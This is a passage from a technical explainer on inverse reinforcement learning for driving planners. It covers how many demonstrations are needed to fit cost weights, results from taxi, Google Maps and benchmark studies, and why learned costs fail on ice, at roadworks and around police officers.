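That many recordings are enough, but usually far more than necessary. Abbeel and Ng use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the difference between a feature's average in the recordings and its true average. The chance that one average is wrong by more than a share τ of its range is at most 2e^(−2τ²m). With k features, the chance that at least one average is wrong by that much is at most k times this limit. The proof requires the whole list of averages to lie within ε/2 of the truth in Euclidean distance, and ensures this by making each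 average accurate to ε/(2√k). For ten features, that means an error of at most 1.6 per cent of the range in each.

Each step is conservative. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a feature's total is zero in half the demonstrations and as large as possible in the other half. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the range instead of half, about a 25th as many demonstrations give the same accuracy. The Euclidean step multiplies the number of demonstrations by k, because it requires averages that are √k times as accurate.

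Ziebart and colleagues point out that accurate averages require a number of demonstrations that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. A maximum-entropy fit reproduces the observed averages exactly, so the only remaining error in them comes from sampling. Suppose, as Abbeel and Ng do, that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most one. The loss then cannot exceed the largest error in any single average, so each average may be wrong by a tenth of its range. Hoeffding's inequality now gives

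m ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 300

for ten features. For 100 features the requirement rises to about 415, whereas the formula of 2004 gives 166,000.

Experiments can succeed with even fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng also tested their method on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. With one feature per region and the same tolerances as before, their formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations, but a few were enough in the experiment to approach the demonstrator's performance.

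In this test, inverse reinforcement learning needed far fewer demonstrations than a program that repeated the demonstrator's action in every square the demonstrations included and moved at random elsewhere. This is because 64 weights describe the task more compactly than a separate action for each of 16,384 squares.

### How precise the weights are

These guarantees concern the performance of the learned policy. To see how precisely data determine the weights themselves, return to the 100 drivers behind the slow truck, of whom 70 overtook. Their choices gave a − b = 0.85, but another 100 drivers might have split 65 to 35, which gives 0.62, or 75 to 25, which gives 1.10. For n drivers of whom a share p overtake, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

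1 / √(n × p(1 − p)) = 1 / √(0.21n)

With n = 100, the standard error is 0.22. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 1.28, which corresponds to between 60 and 78 per cent of drivers overtaking. This is precise enough to show that drivers mind a unit of delay more than a unit of closeness, but not how much more. Halving the standard error takes four times as many drivers, so it would fall to 0.11 with 400 drivers and 0.02 with 10,000.

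Drivers who nearly all make the same choice reveal less about the strength of their preference. If 95 of the 100 had overtaken, the standard error would be 0.46. If all 100 had, the estimate would have no upper limit, since every increase in a − b would make the recordings a little more probable. Collisions raise the same problem, because drivers avoid them almost every time. This may be partly why Huang and colleagues got better results by setting the collision weight by hand.

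The truck formula is a special case of a general result. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that with a linear reward, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. If the assumed form is right and each action has only one possible outcome, no method can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

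They proved the same rate for how much worse the fitted model matches the demonstrator than a model with the best weights would. Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank only in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting such an error tenfold seemed to take 100 times as much data. The new result reduces that to ten times as much.

The theory also predicts that, for large n, a model with d fitted weights will give new demonstrations an average log-probability about d/(2n) below what the best weights would give. With ten weights and 100 demonstrations, the shortfall is 0.05, so the fitted model assigns a typical new demonstration a probability about 5 per cent lower than the best weights would. This rule of thumb assumes that the model's form is right. If the form is wrong, the shortfall can be larger, though it still shrinks as 1/n, and more data cannot remove the error that remains even with the best weights.

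Behaviour cloning achieves the same rate if a policy with d parameters can represent the driver, so neither method needs less data in general. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, ignoring computation, IRL is preferable when the demonstrator's reward has a simple description but the policy does not, and cloning is preferable in the opposite case.

### Why variety matters more than volume

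In the guarantee for the weights, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count an error only to the extent that it changes behaviour in the demonstrated environment. Individual weights can therefore be badly wrong even when the measured error is small.

The two trucks from the previous section show how this happens. One causes a full unit of delay and the other half a unit, and the true weights are 2.85 on delay and 2 on closeness. The estimate of the delay weight is

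(log-odds of overtaking truck 1 − log-odds of overtaking truck 2) / (difference in delay)

where the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). With 50 drivers behind each truck, the standard error of the top line is about 0.43. Dividing by a difference in delay of 0.5 gives a standard error of 0.85 for the weight, so the estimate is rough but usable.

Suppose that the second truck causes 0.9 units of delay instead of 0.5. The top line is about as uncertain as before, but the difference in delay is only 0.1, so the standard error of the weight rises to 4.3. With an error that large, we can hardly tell from the data whether drivers dislike delay at all. It would take about 2,500 drivers behind these two similar trucks to match the precision we got from 100 drivers behind the original pair.

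Hours of driving are therefore a poor measure of a data set. An hour behind the same car at a steady speed yields 36,000 snapshots at ten per second, but it reveals little more about the driver's trade-offs than the first few minutes. This is why Morales and Ferreri had to raise the share of slow moments in their sample by hand.

### A separate cost for every situation

A few shared weights keep the data requirement low because each recording helps to determine all of them. Without shared features, researchers can estimate the action probabilities for a state only from visits to that state. In the previous section's model with 1,000 states and five actions, a policy consists of 4,000 independent probabilities. Visiting each state 100 times, the number that gave a standard error of 0.22 for a choice between two options, would take 100,000 visits in total. Real drivers return to some states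 constantly and to others almost never, so it would take many more than 100,000 visits to reach 100 in every state.

A thousand states is also very few for traffic. Dividing position and speed into ten steps each, for just three cars, gives a million combinations. An earlier guarantee for recovering the reward itself required demonstrations that cover all states reasonably evenly, and highway recordings fall far short of that. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result for linear rewards doesn't require such even coverage, provided that the demonstrator's behaviour depends on every reward weight.

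### What studies have used

Published data sets range from minutes of driving to routes that cover most of the world's roads. The largest was used to learn route choice in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) describes this work as the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. Its states are road segments and its actions are turns, so the learned cost function can help choose roads but cannot steer a car.

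| Study | Task | Data used for fitting | What the fit determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Simulated highway, one driving style | One two-minute drive (1,200 snapshots) | 15 weights |
| Huang and colleagues, 2020 | Real highway, one driver | 35 stretches of five seconds | 7 weights |
| Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022 | City streets | 10,564 examples | 7 weights |
| Ziebart and colleagues | Taxi routes around Pittsburgh | About 1,850 trips by 25 drivers | 22 weights |
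| Barnes and colleagues | Routes worldwide | Trips on the scale of hundreds of millions | A neural network and separate values for road segments |

Counts in different units can't be compared directly. The 1,200 snapshots in the first row come from a single drive, and neighbouring snapshots are nearly identical, so they contain far less information than 1,200 separate drives would.

By the rule of thumb, some of these studies seem to have had more data than they needed to fit their weights. With seven weights and 10,564 examples, the estimated shortfall is about 0.0003, so more examples of the same kind would hardly have reduced the city-driving planner's remaining errors. With 35 stretches, the estimated shortfall is 0.1, so a larger sample could still help somewhat.

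### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too circular. They fitted the weights to only a fifth of the remaining trips, about 1,850, which is far less driving than the 100,000 miles collected, and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

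The 22 features count the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on roads with different numbers of lanes, and the turns of each type, from straight on to hard left. All 25 drivers share one set of weights. The road network has more than 300,000 segments, many of which probably never appeared in the training trips. The model can still assign a cost to those segments because it describes each segment by its features, not its location.

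For the test, each model received the start and destination of a trip and predicted the route:

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log-probability of the actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Probabilities at each junction | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Lowest cost, with the weights of the junction model | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
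| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model was significantly better than the others on every measure. Based on the difference in log-probability, it made a typical actual route nearly three times as probable as the junction-by-junction model did. It predicted 53 per cent of trips almost completely, compared with 43 per cent for choosing the fastest route.

It still missed nearly half of them. With 22 weights and 1,850 trips, the rule of thumb gives a shortfall of only 0.006, so a shortage of trips probably doesn't explain the misses. They may instead occur because the features leave out current traffic, or because drivers who know the city disagree about the best way across it.

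### Two hundred million road segments

Barnes and colleagues worked with a graph of about 200 million states. They chose to learn a reward partly because one reward serves every destination. With S road segments, the size of a table of rewards is proportional to S. A table of policies has to list a turn at every segment for every possible destination, so its size is proportional to S². Google can also calculate the rewards in advance and use a fast search algorithm when somebody asks for a route.

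Barnes and colleagues compared several forms of reward in a smaller set of metropolitan areas. In the table, "exact" is the share of trips whose route the model predicted perfectly. "Overlap" is the number of segments the predicted and actual routes share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last four rows all use their IRL algorithm.

| Route model | Cars: exact | Cars: overlap | Two-wheelers: exact | Two-wheelers: overlap |
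|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40.3% | 65.7% | 45.1% | 70.5% |
| Travel time with hand-designed penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% | 44.8% | 71.5% |
| Learned weighted sum | 45.5% | 69.7% | 49.4% | 73.2% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 69.6% | 50.0% | 73.4% |
| Separate values for road segments | 49.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 75.2% |
| Neural network and separate values | 50.3% | 70.9% | 55.6% | 75.9% |

For cars, the learned weighted sum gained 2.8 percentage points over the hand-designed model in exact predictions. The most flexible reward gained 7.6 points, and most of the difference came from the separate values for road segments. These values can capture something particular to one street, such as an error in the map or a junction that people avoid. Enormous data sets are useful here because only trips near that street can reveal it. The weighted sum probably needed only a tiny fraction of the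 trips, but the comparison cannot confirm this because it varies the form of the reward and not the amount of data.

However, the separate values alone gave the recorded car routes an average negative log-likelihood of 26.7, compared with 3.9 for the weighted sum (lower is better). With separate values, the model picked the right route more often but assigned very low probabilities to some of the routes people took. Adding the neural network lowered the average to 2.9.

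Worldwide, the combined model predicted 49.6 per cent of car trips exactly, compared with 42.8 per cent for the hand-designed model and 38.9 per cent for travel time alone. The corresponding overlaps were 72.1, 69.1 and 65.4 per cent. Barnes and colleagues report a relative improvement in exact predictions over the hand-designed model of 15.9 per cent for driving and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers.

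All the trips came from people using Google's navigation mode, which showed them a suggested route, so their choices presumably reflect Google's earlier recommendations to some extent. Collecting more trips the same way would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't remove that influence.

### Where the 32 million samples come from

Chandra and colleagues' claim about 32 million samples appears in nearly the same words in an earlier paper, *Using Graph-Theoretic Machine Learning to Predict Human Driver Behavior* (Chandra, Bera and Manocha, 2021). Both papers cite *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), which involves no driving or human behaviour.

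Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict what simulated agents would do on an 11-by-11 grid with walls and a few coloured objects. In one set of experiments, every agent had its own fixed rewards for four objects and planned the best way to collect them. The network used records of an agent's past behaviour to predict its next step, the object it would end up taking and the squares it would pass through.

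It is debatable whether this is IRL. Rabinowitz and colleagues contrast their network with IRL because it can make predictions without inferring a reward. But they describe one experiment as "effectively performing few-shot inverse reinforcement learning", because the network learned to work out an agent's goal from a few observations.

The number most likely comes from the training settings in the appendix. For all experiments except the simplest, Rabinowitz and colleagues used 2 million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million examples in total. Each example pairs some of a simulated agent's past behaviour with a new situation in which to predict what the agent does. A computer can generate such examples as needed, and the same agents can appear in many of them. In one experiment, all the training behaviour came from 120 agents.

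Chandra and colleagues write that the method requires this many samples "for optimum performance", but Rabinowitz and colleagues did not claim that. They say they picked sensible-looking settings without tuning them systematically, and they did not look for the smallest number of examples that would work. For the simplest agents, which moved at random, they used 40,000 batches, or 640,000 examples.

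The study's main finding, however, was that after its long training the network needed very few observations of each new agent. A single past trajectory could be enough to tell whether an agent would take a longer route to a favourite object or go to the nearest one. A comparable system for traffic might need a great deal of simulated or recorded driving for its initial training, but only a short observation of each new driver.

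Chandra and colleagues also object that learned rewards fit only the kinds of scenario found in the training data. This objection does not depend on the 32 million figure and is harder to answer.

### Demonstrations, simulation and computing time

A method that needs few demonstrations may still need a lot of simulation. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds for a two-minute drive, and each round included a complete reinforcement learning problem. In other applications, solving such a problem can take millions of simulated steps, but it requires no more human driving. In an extreme case, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the more advanced simulated agents in *Machine Theory of Mind* for over 100 million steps before their own network could observe them.

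Wu and colleagues compared approximations whose computing times differed enormously on the same recordings. Computing was the main obstacle for Barnes and colleagues. The features of the whole road network did not fit into fast memory even for a single step of the fitting, so they divided the world into regions, fitted a separate reward for each, and merged road segments that offered drivers no choice.

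The researchers also shortened the calculation. Their algorithm accounts for all possible routes only for a set number of turns, then assumes that the driver follows the best route to the destination. When the cost function was a weighted sum, the algorithm predicted 45.5 per cent of car trips exactly, about the same as the full maximum-entropy calculation at 45.2 per cent. A method that needs less computation because it considers only the best route throughout reached 42.4 per cent. The full worldwide model took so much computation to train that they made these comparisons only in the smaller set of metropolitan areas.

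The number of demonstrations becomes the main limit when a cost function has many parts that can each be learned only from particular recordings. For example, it may have a separate value for each street or separate weights for each driver. If each driver needs 35 recorded stretches, 1,000 drivers need 35,000. Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, go further and learn a distribution of cost functions for each driver. Neural networks can also need more data than a weighted sum, because they have to learn the shape of the cost as well as the weights.

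Estimating even one weight can require a huge data set if that weight matters only in a rare situation. The estimate for the truck had a standard error of 0.22 because 100 drivers faced the choice. If a situation arises once in 10,000 hours of driving, recording 100 drivers facing it takes about a million hours.

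## How do learned cost functions fail on rare or unusual roads?

A planner can use learned weights for delay and closeness on any road where it can measure both, so Chandra and colleagues' untested objection that learned rewards fit only familiar scenarios is too sweeping. The weights may still give wrong results on a new road for at least four reasons, and recording more ordinary driving fixes none of them. A feature that matters on the new road may never have varied in the recordings. Several sets of weights may have fitted the recordings equally well but give different results on the new road. The researchers may have left out a feature that the new road requires, or drivers may weigh the same features differently there.

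### How often a rare condition appears in the data

If drivers meet a certain condition once every 10,000 miles on average, a data set of 15,000 miles will contain an average of 1.5 encounters. Assuming encounters are independent, there is a 22 per cent chance that it contains none. At that rate, recording 100 encounters would take about a million miles of driving.

Crashes are much rarer. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), the American road safety agency's annual summary, the United States had about 6.18 million police-reported crashes in 3.294 trillion vehicle miles, or one every 533,000 miles. Fatal crashes occurred about once every 91 million miles.

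Public data sets are small by comparison. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that nuPlan, a data set widely used to train and test planners, contains 1,282 hours of driving from four cities. That is about 26,000 miles at an assumed average of 20 miles per hour.

| Event | Average number in 26,000 miles | Miles needed for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition met once in 10,000 miles | 2.6 | 1 million |
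| Police-reported crash | 0.05 | 53 million |
| Fatal crash | 0.0003 | 9.1 billion |

A crash often involves several vehicles, so a particular car's chance of being in one is somewhat higher than the table suggests. But even if it were twice as high, only about one in ten data sets of this size would contain a crash involving the recording car.

The averages also don't show where the miles were driven. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a driving simulator, reports that Las Vegas supplies by far the most nuPlan scenarios and Boston the fewest, with Pittsburgh and Singapore in between. Snow is therefore probably rarer in nuPlan than in American driving as a whole. Encounters with the same condition can also closely resemble each other. For example, twenty recordings of cars passing the same roadworks show only one layout.

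A car meets some rare condition quite often, even though each kind is rare, so an engineer can't dismiss them all as too unlikely to matter. For example, if there are 200 kinds and each occurs once in 10,000 miles, a car meets one every 50 miles on average.

### A feature that never varied

Recordings change a feature's weight only if the feature's observed and expected values differ, so they have no effect on the weight of a feature that has the same value in the recording and in every candidate.

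Skid risk on ice is an example. Suppose that tyres can provide about 8 m/s² of braking or cornering on a dry road and about 1 m/s² on ice. Let the skid feature be 1 if a trajectory requires more than the tyres can provide, and 0 otherwise. If no candidate requires more than 5 m/s², the feature is 0 for every candidate on a dry road, so training on dry-road data leaves its weight at its starting value. Wu and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, which would pull a nonzero starting weight towards zero.

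Now put the slow truck on an icy road, where overtaking has a skid risk of 1 and following has none. Suppose that drivers' true weights are 2.85 on delay, 2 on closeness and 3 on skid risk. Then

P(overtake) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 + 3 − 2.85)) ≈ 0.10

A model fitted on dry roads may have the first two weights exactly right, but because its weight on skid risk is zero, it still predicts that 70 per cent of drivers will overtake, and a planner using it would overtake too.

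Collisions are absent from most recordings but appear in some of the candidates, so we can infer from the fit that drivers avoid them, though not how strongly. On a dry road, neither the recordings nor the candidates contain a skid, so we can't infer the same about skids.

An engineer who foresees ice can set the skid weight by hand, but could easily overlook the need to. When Wu and colleagues fitted their model to cars driving freely through a roundabout, the weight on sideways acceleration was a thousandth of the weight on forward acceleration, even though they had scaled both features to the same range. Perhaps the drivers didn't mind sideways acceleration, or perhaps the candidate trajectories differed too little in it for its weight to be estimated reliably. In either case, these weights would do almost nothing to make a planner slow down for an icy bend.

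### Weights that agree on one road and disagree on another

Several pairs of weights, as before, fit the drivers behind the slow truck equally well. Consider a new road where overtaking has a delay of 1 and a closeness of 2, perhaps because roadworks have narrowed the lanes, and following has a delay of 2 and a closeness of 0. Overtaking costs a + 2b and following costs 2a, so

P(overtake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − 2b)))

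| Weight on delay (a) | Weight on closeness (b) | Predicted to overtake the slow truck | Predicted to overtake on the new road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 2.85 | 2 | 70% | 24% |
| 0.42 | −0.42 | 70% | 78% |

A planner with the first set of weights overtakes on the new road, and one with the second set follows.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* compares ways of choosing a behaviour when several rewards fit the data. Many methods use whichever reward the fitting returns, which is safe only if that reward is the right one. Others look for the behaviour with the smallest worst-case or average loss over all the rewards that fit.

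Suppose b could be anything from 0 to 2, with a always 0.85 higher. On the new road, overtaking could then be up to 1.15 worse than following, and following up to 0.85 worse than overtaking. The worst-case rule therefore selects following. The average rule also selects following, by a narrow margin, if all values of b are equally likely. But if b could be no higher than 1.5, both rules would select overtaking.

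The recordings don't supply that upper limit. *Generalizing Behavior* also needs limits on the rewards, and it criticises earlier methods for choosing limits that favour some policies over others before any data arrive. Its own limits treat all policies equally. It then shows that a planner can obtain the average-case behaviour by using the average of the rewards that fit the data. Treating all policies as equally likely is a reasonable default when nothing else is known about the expert. We usually know more about drivers, for example that they don't enjoy being close to other cars, and using that knowledge seems better.

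### A feature nobody listed

Some roads require a feature that the cost function does not have. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds simulations from dashcam videos of roadworks, lists things found there that are rare elsewhere: arrow boards and temporary signs, lane closures that contradict the map, and police officers directing traffic with gestures.

The 2022 city planner by Huang, Liu and colleagues uses a cost function with seven features, none of which changes when an officer raises a hand to stop traffic. The function treats the officer as one more road user to avoid hitting, so the lowest-cost trajectory may go around the officer, and no choice of weights can make the planner respond to the signal.

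If a model has no feature for officers, recording more drivers who obey them can make its other weights less accurate. Suppose drivers at a clear junction either go or wait, waiting causes one unit of delay, and the true weight on delay is 2.85. With that weight, the model predicts that about 95 per cent go. If an officer holds back one driver in ten, only 85 per cent go. The model can fit this only by lowering the weight on delay to 1.74, and it then predicts too much waiting at junctions with no officer.

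A cost function can also include a feature but measure it wrongly. *WZPlanner* (2026), which describes a planner for roadworks, notes that hard shoulders may temporarily become traffic lanes and that detours may be missing from the map. A feature that penalises leaving the mapped lanes would then push the car away from the only correct route. Roadworks are also dangerous, with 891 deaths at American sites in 2022.

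A poor list of features can cause failures on ordinary roads too. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt an IRL driver model that other researchers had used to plan an automated car's motion around people. Its four features were keeping a preferred speed, keeping to the lane, staying on the road and avoiding other cars. They fitted separate weights to each lane change, using drone footage of German motorways. They used only lane changes to the left. Drivers in Germany must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model had no feature for that rule.

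The fitting worked for 3,279 of the 5,581 lane changes. In most of the other cases, it seems to have moved toward rewarding drivers for departing from their preferred speed, which Siebinga and colleagues had set at each driver's highest recorded speed. The researchers then put every successfully fitted model back in the situation it came from and gave it the exact future movements of the surrounding cars. All the human drivers had changed lanes safely.

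| What the model did | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the driver had | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed in its lane | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the shape of the collision feature, which was a fixed bell-shaped curve around each car. Real drivers moved into the area under that curve when they entered a gap in the left lane, and fitting this behavior required a low weight on collision. Moving left still added to the fitted model's cost, so the model stayed behind the slower car and, with so little weight on collision, ran into it.

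When the models did change lanes, they did so later than the human drivers. The average time gap to the vehicle ahead at that moment was 0.85 seconds for the models and 1.05 seconds for the humans.

The test has two weaknesses. First, each set of weights came from a single lane change, although Siebinga and colleagues blame the features and expect more data to help only slightly. Second, the models planned only a fifth of a second ahead, during which a car at the average recorded speed travels about six metres. A longer horizon might well have prevented some of the collisions, but they did not try one. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against this model and similar distance-based collision features than against IRL in general.

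### Trade-offs that change with the weather

A cost function can include every relevant feature and still fail if drivers change how they weigh those features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a roughly consistent reward throughout their data, so the reward they learn is an average.

Suppose drivers' weights are 2.85 on delay and 2 on closeness in dry weather, but the weight on closeness doubles to 4 in snow because cars take longer to stop. Behind the slow truck, 70 per cent of drivers overtake in dry weather and 24 per cent in snow. If 5 per cent of the recordings come from snow, 68 per cent of all recorded drivers overtake, and a model with constant weights predicts 68 per cent in both conditions. The prediction is 2 points too low in dry weather and 44 points too high in snow. A test on a similar mixture of recordings would show a small average error, so the failure in snow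 would be easy to miss.

Weights may differ even between ordinary situations. Wu and colleagues fitted one set to cars driving freely through a roundabout and another to cars merging into one. The weight on jerk, relative to the weight on forward acceleration, was 0.363 for free driving and 0.007 for merging. This fifty-fold difference is hard to interpret because the merging model had two additional features and Wu and colleagues scaled every feature by its largest value in the data. Still, it is a reason to doubt that weights learned in one situation will work in another.

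The weights can also vary. Rosbach, in a doctoral thesis on planning for automated cars, uses deep learning to predict a reward function for each situation. A simpler way is to add a feature for closeness in snow, which equals closeness when it is snowing and zero otherwise. This lets closeness have a different weight in snow, but learning that weight requires recordings from snow or some other source of information. The feature is zero in every dry recording, so dry recordings alone leave its weight at its starting value.

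### How well learned costs transfer to new merges

To test whether their weights carried over to roads outside the training data, Wu and colleagues fitted four methods to American roundabouts and then applied them, without further fitting, to merges with different road layouts. Three of the methods learn a weighted sum and differ in how they approximate the alternatives. The fourth, guided cost learning, uses one neural network for the cost and another to generate trajectories. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual paths, in metres.

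| Method | Free driving, training roundabout | Free driving, new road | Merging, training roundabout | Merging, new road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, sampling | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Weighted sum, quadratic approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Weighted sum, single best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

The sampling method's error rose to about three and a half times its previous value for free driving but stayed below a metre, and it hardly changed for merging. The error of guided cost learning rose from 3.73 to 46.70 metres, which makes its predictions useless.

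This is weak evidence against neural networks. The training set contained only 80 trajectories of free driving and 150 pairs of merging cars, which Wu and colleagues suggest was too little for a network. Guided cost learning was already nearly four metres off on the roundabout it had trained on, so it had learned little that could transfer. The three linear methods also had the advantage of features that people had chosen to suit driving, while the network received only raw trajectories.

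The new roads were ordinary merges with a different shape, where the same four or six features still described what mattered. In Wu and colleagues' method, the candidate trajectories also share the start and goal of the recorded trajectory, which probably limits how far a prediction can differ from it. The results support using a weighted sum of features on a new road of a familiar kind, but they don't show how well it would work around ice, police officers or crashed cars.

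### Tests at roadworks and accident sites

Few studies test learned driving costs in conditions that are rare in the training data, and none seem to test IRL on snow or ice. The closest is *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024), a simulator test that includes a planner with a cost learned by IRL.

The DTPP planner (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) generates up to 30 candidate trajectories, predicts how other road users would respond to each, and picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost combines four features of the car's own motion, a collision feature and five features that a neural network learns. Another network sets the weights to suit the situation. The researchers trained the planner on 100,000 scenarios from nuPlan and fitted the cost with maximum-entropy IRL.

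Hallgarten and colleagues built the interPlan benchmark from recorded nuPlan scenes. They made some unusual by adding traffic cones, parked vehicles, crashed cars or people stepping into the road, and in others they required the car to change lanes in traffic. The benchmark has eight types of scene, with ten examples of each. None of the planners had trained on the altered scenes. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a planner gets 0 for a scene if it causes a collision or gets stuck behind the obstacle.

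| Planner | Ordinary scenes | All interPlan scenes | Roadworks | Accident sites | Lane changes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written cost) | 92 | 42 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| IDM (car-following formula) | 77 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| DTPP (cost learned by IRL) | 73 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 93% |
| PDM-Open (learned, ignores other vehicles) | 54 | 25 | 13 | 0 | 43% |
| GameFormer (learned) | 75 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 87% |
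| GC-PGP (learned, outputs waypoints) | 55 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Urban Driver (learned, outputs waypoints) | 50 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 47% |

DTPP's score fell from 73 on ordinary scenes to 25 on interPlan's unusual ones. Every other planner also lost more than half its score, partly because interPlan also penalizes failing to pass an obstacle or complete a lane change. IDM and PDM-Closed had high collision-free rates, but these are less impressive because neither planner can change lanes and neither ever reached its target lane.

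The test doesn't show how much of the drop in DTPP's score was due to its cost function. Its candidate trajectories follow the centre of a lane at different speeds, so it probably had none that moved slightly sideways to pass a parked car. It scored 10 in those scenes, while PDM-Closed, which does generate such candidates, scored 74. DTPP's predictions may have failed too, because ordinary recordings contain almost no crashed cars that overlap, and a planner has to work out that they will not drive on.

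Scores on interPlan have risen greatly since then. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports 74 for a planner that combines rules with a language model, and *TerraZero* reports 70.87 for a policy trained in simulation without human demonstrations. That policy had trained on computer-generated scenes with cones, crashed cars and people crossing unexpectedly, so the kinds of scene in interPlan were not new to it. Distelzweig and colleagues add that interPlan covers only a few maps and a single model of how other cars behave, so a high score doesn't guarantee good driving on other unusual roads.

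### What a planner can still find by searching

A planner with a learned cost has an advantage over a cloned policy because it can search for actions that nobody demonstrated. If two crashed cars block the lane, a cloned policy has no recorded action to copy, but a planner can generate several trajectories, calculate that going straight ends in a collision, and choose to stop or change lanes. To do this, the planner needs a weight on collisions but no recordings of accidents.

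The interPlan results give this argument some support. DTPP was the only planner in the original comparison that scored above zero at accident sites. In at least one of these scenes, it changed lanes before reaching the stationary cars. Hallgarten and colleagues point out that the two lowest-scoring planners were the ones that output waypoints directly instead of choosing among feasible trajectories.

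But the same results also show that other things matter more than a cost inferred from people. PDM-Closed, which searches with a hand-written cost, scored higher than DTPP overall. *TerraZero* lists results for SPDM, a variant of PDM-Closed that considers more candidates. SPDM scored 42 on interPlan with 15 candidates at each step and 63.66 with 60. Its score on ordinary scenes fell slightly, from 92.28 to 91.60. A wider search therefore helped a great deal in unusual scenes without any new information about what drivers want.

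Planners that imitate human driving have also improved. FlowDrive, a more recent one, scored 36.96 on interPlan, well above DTPP. Using PDM-Closed's hand-written scoring function to choose among FlowDrive's trajectories raised its score to 44.05. It seems that imitation can produce useful candidates in unusual scenes, and a cost function can then improve the choice among them.

Searching helps only if the list of candidates contains a sensible action and the cost function ranks it first. On the icy road, the planner with no weight on skid risk searches correctly but still chooses to overtake. Considering more candidates would not change this, and could make the choice worse by adding actions that lead to a skid but have a low calculated cost.

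One safeguard is to remove dangerous trajectories before ranking the rest by the learned cost. The planner in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) generates a varied set of trajectories, discards those that fail a simple safety check, and scores the others with a model trained by maximum-entropy IRL on more than 500 hours of driving in Las Vegas. It drove a real car in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip, where it dealt with drivers cutting in, sudden braking ahead and hotel drop-off zones.

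These situations were difficult but not new, since the training data came from the same city. At 20 miles per hour, 500 hours of driving covers about 10,000 miles, so a condition that occurs once in 10,000 miles would appear once on average. Engineers can write the safety check without recordings of such a condition, but they have to foresee it. A check that assumes dry-road braking distances would allow trajectories that end in a skid on ice.

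## Does a neural network in place of the weighted sum remove the limit?

A neural network removes the limit on the shape of the cost function, but it cannot supply information that the recordings lack. Some drivers speed except when a police car is near. A weighted sum with one weight for speeding and another for closeness to police cannot represent this, because speeding adds the same amount to the cost wherever the police are. A network given the same two measurements can make speeding costly only near a police car. It can also learn how the cost rises as the time gap h shrinks, whereas with a weighted sum a person has to choose a curve, such as e^(−h) or e^(−h²).

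### Building the features automatically

The most cautious change is to keep the weighted sum but have a computer build its features. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) started from many simple measurements, most of them irrelevant, and joined the useful ones with a logical "and", as in "fast and near a police car". They tested the method on a simulated highway, where one of the demonstrators was an "outlaw" who drove fast except near police cars. The table shows how well several methods reproduced the outlaw's driving on a new stretch of highway.

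| Method | Wrong actions | Distance from the outlaw's feature averages | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlaw (demonstrator) | 0% | 0 | 2.38 |
| Constructed features | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.38 |
| Maximum margin with added features | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.06 |
| Maximum margin, weighted sum | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.06 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.06 |
| Random actions | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.05 |

The first three methods chose wrong actions about equally often, but they drove very differently. Both maximum-margin methods soon slowed to the lowest speed and stayed there. The version with added features failed because it could build new features but not discard irrelevant ones. When Levine and colleagues started it from a single relevant speed feature, it drove fast enough but often sped past police cars.

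The test gave the linear methods many irrelevant features, so it does not show how well they would have done with a few well-chosen ones.

### Replacing the sum with a network

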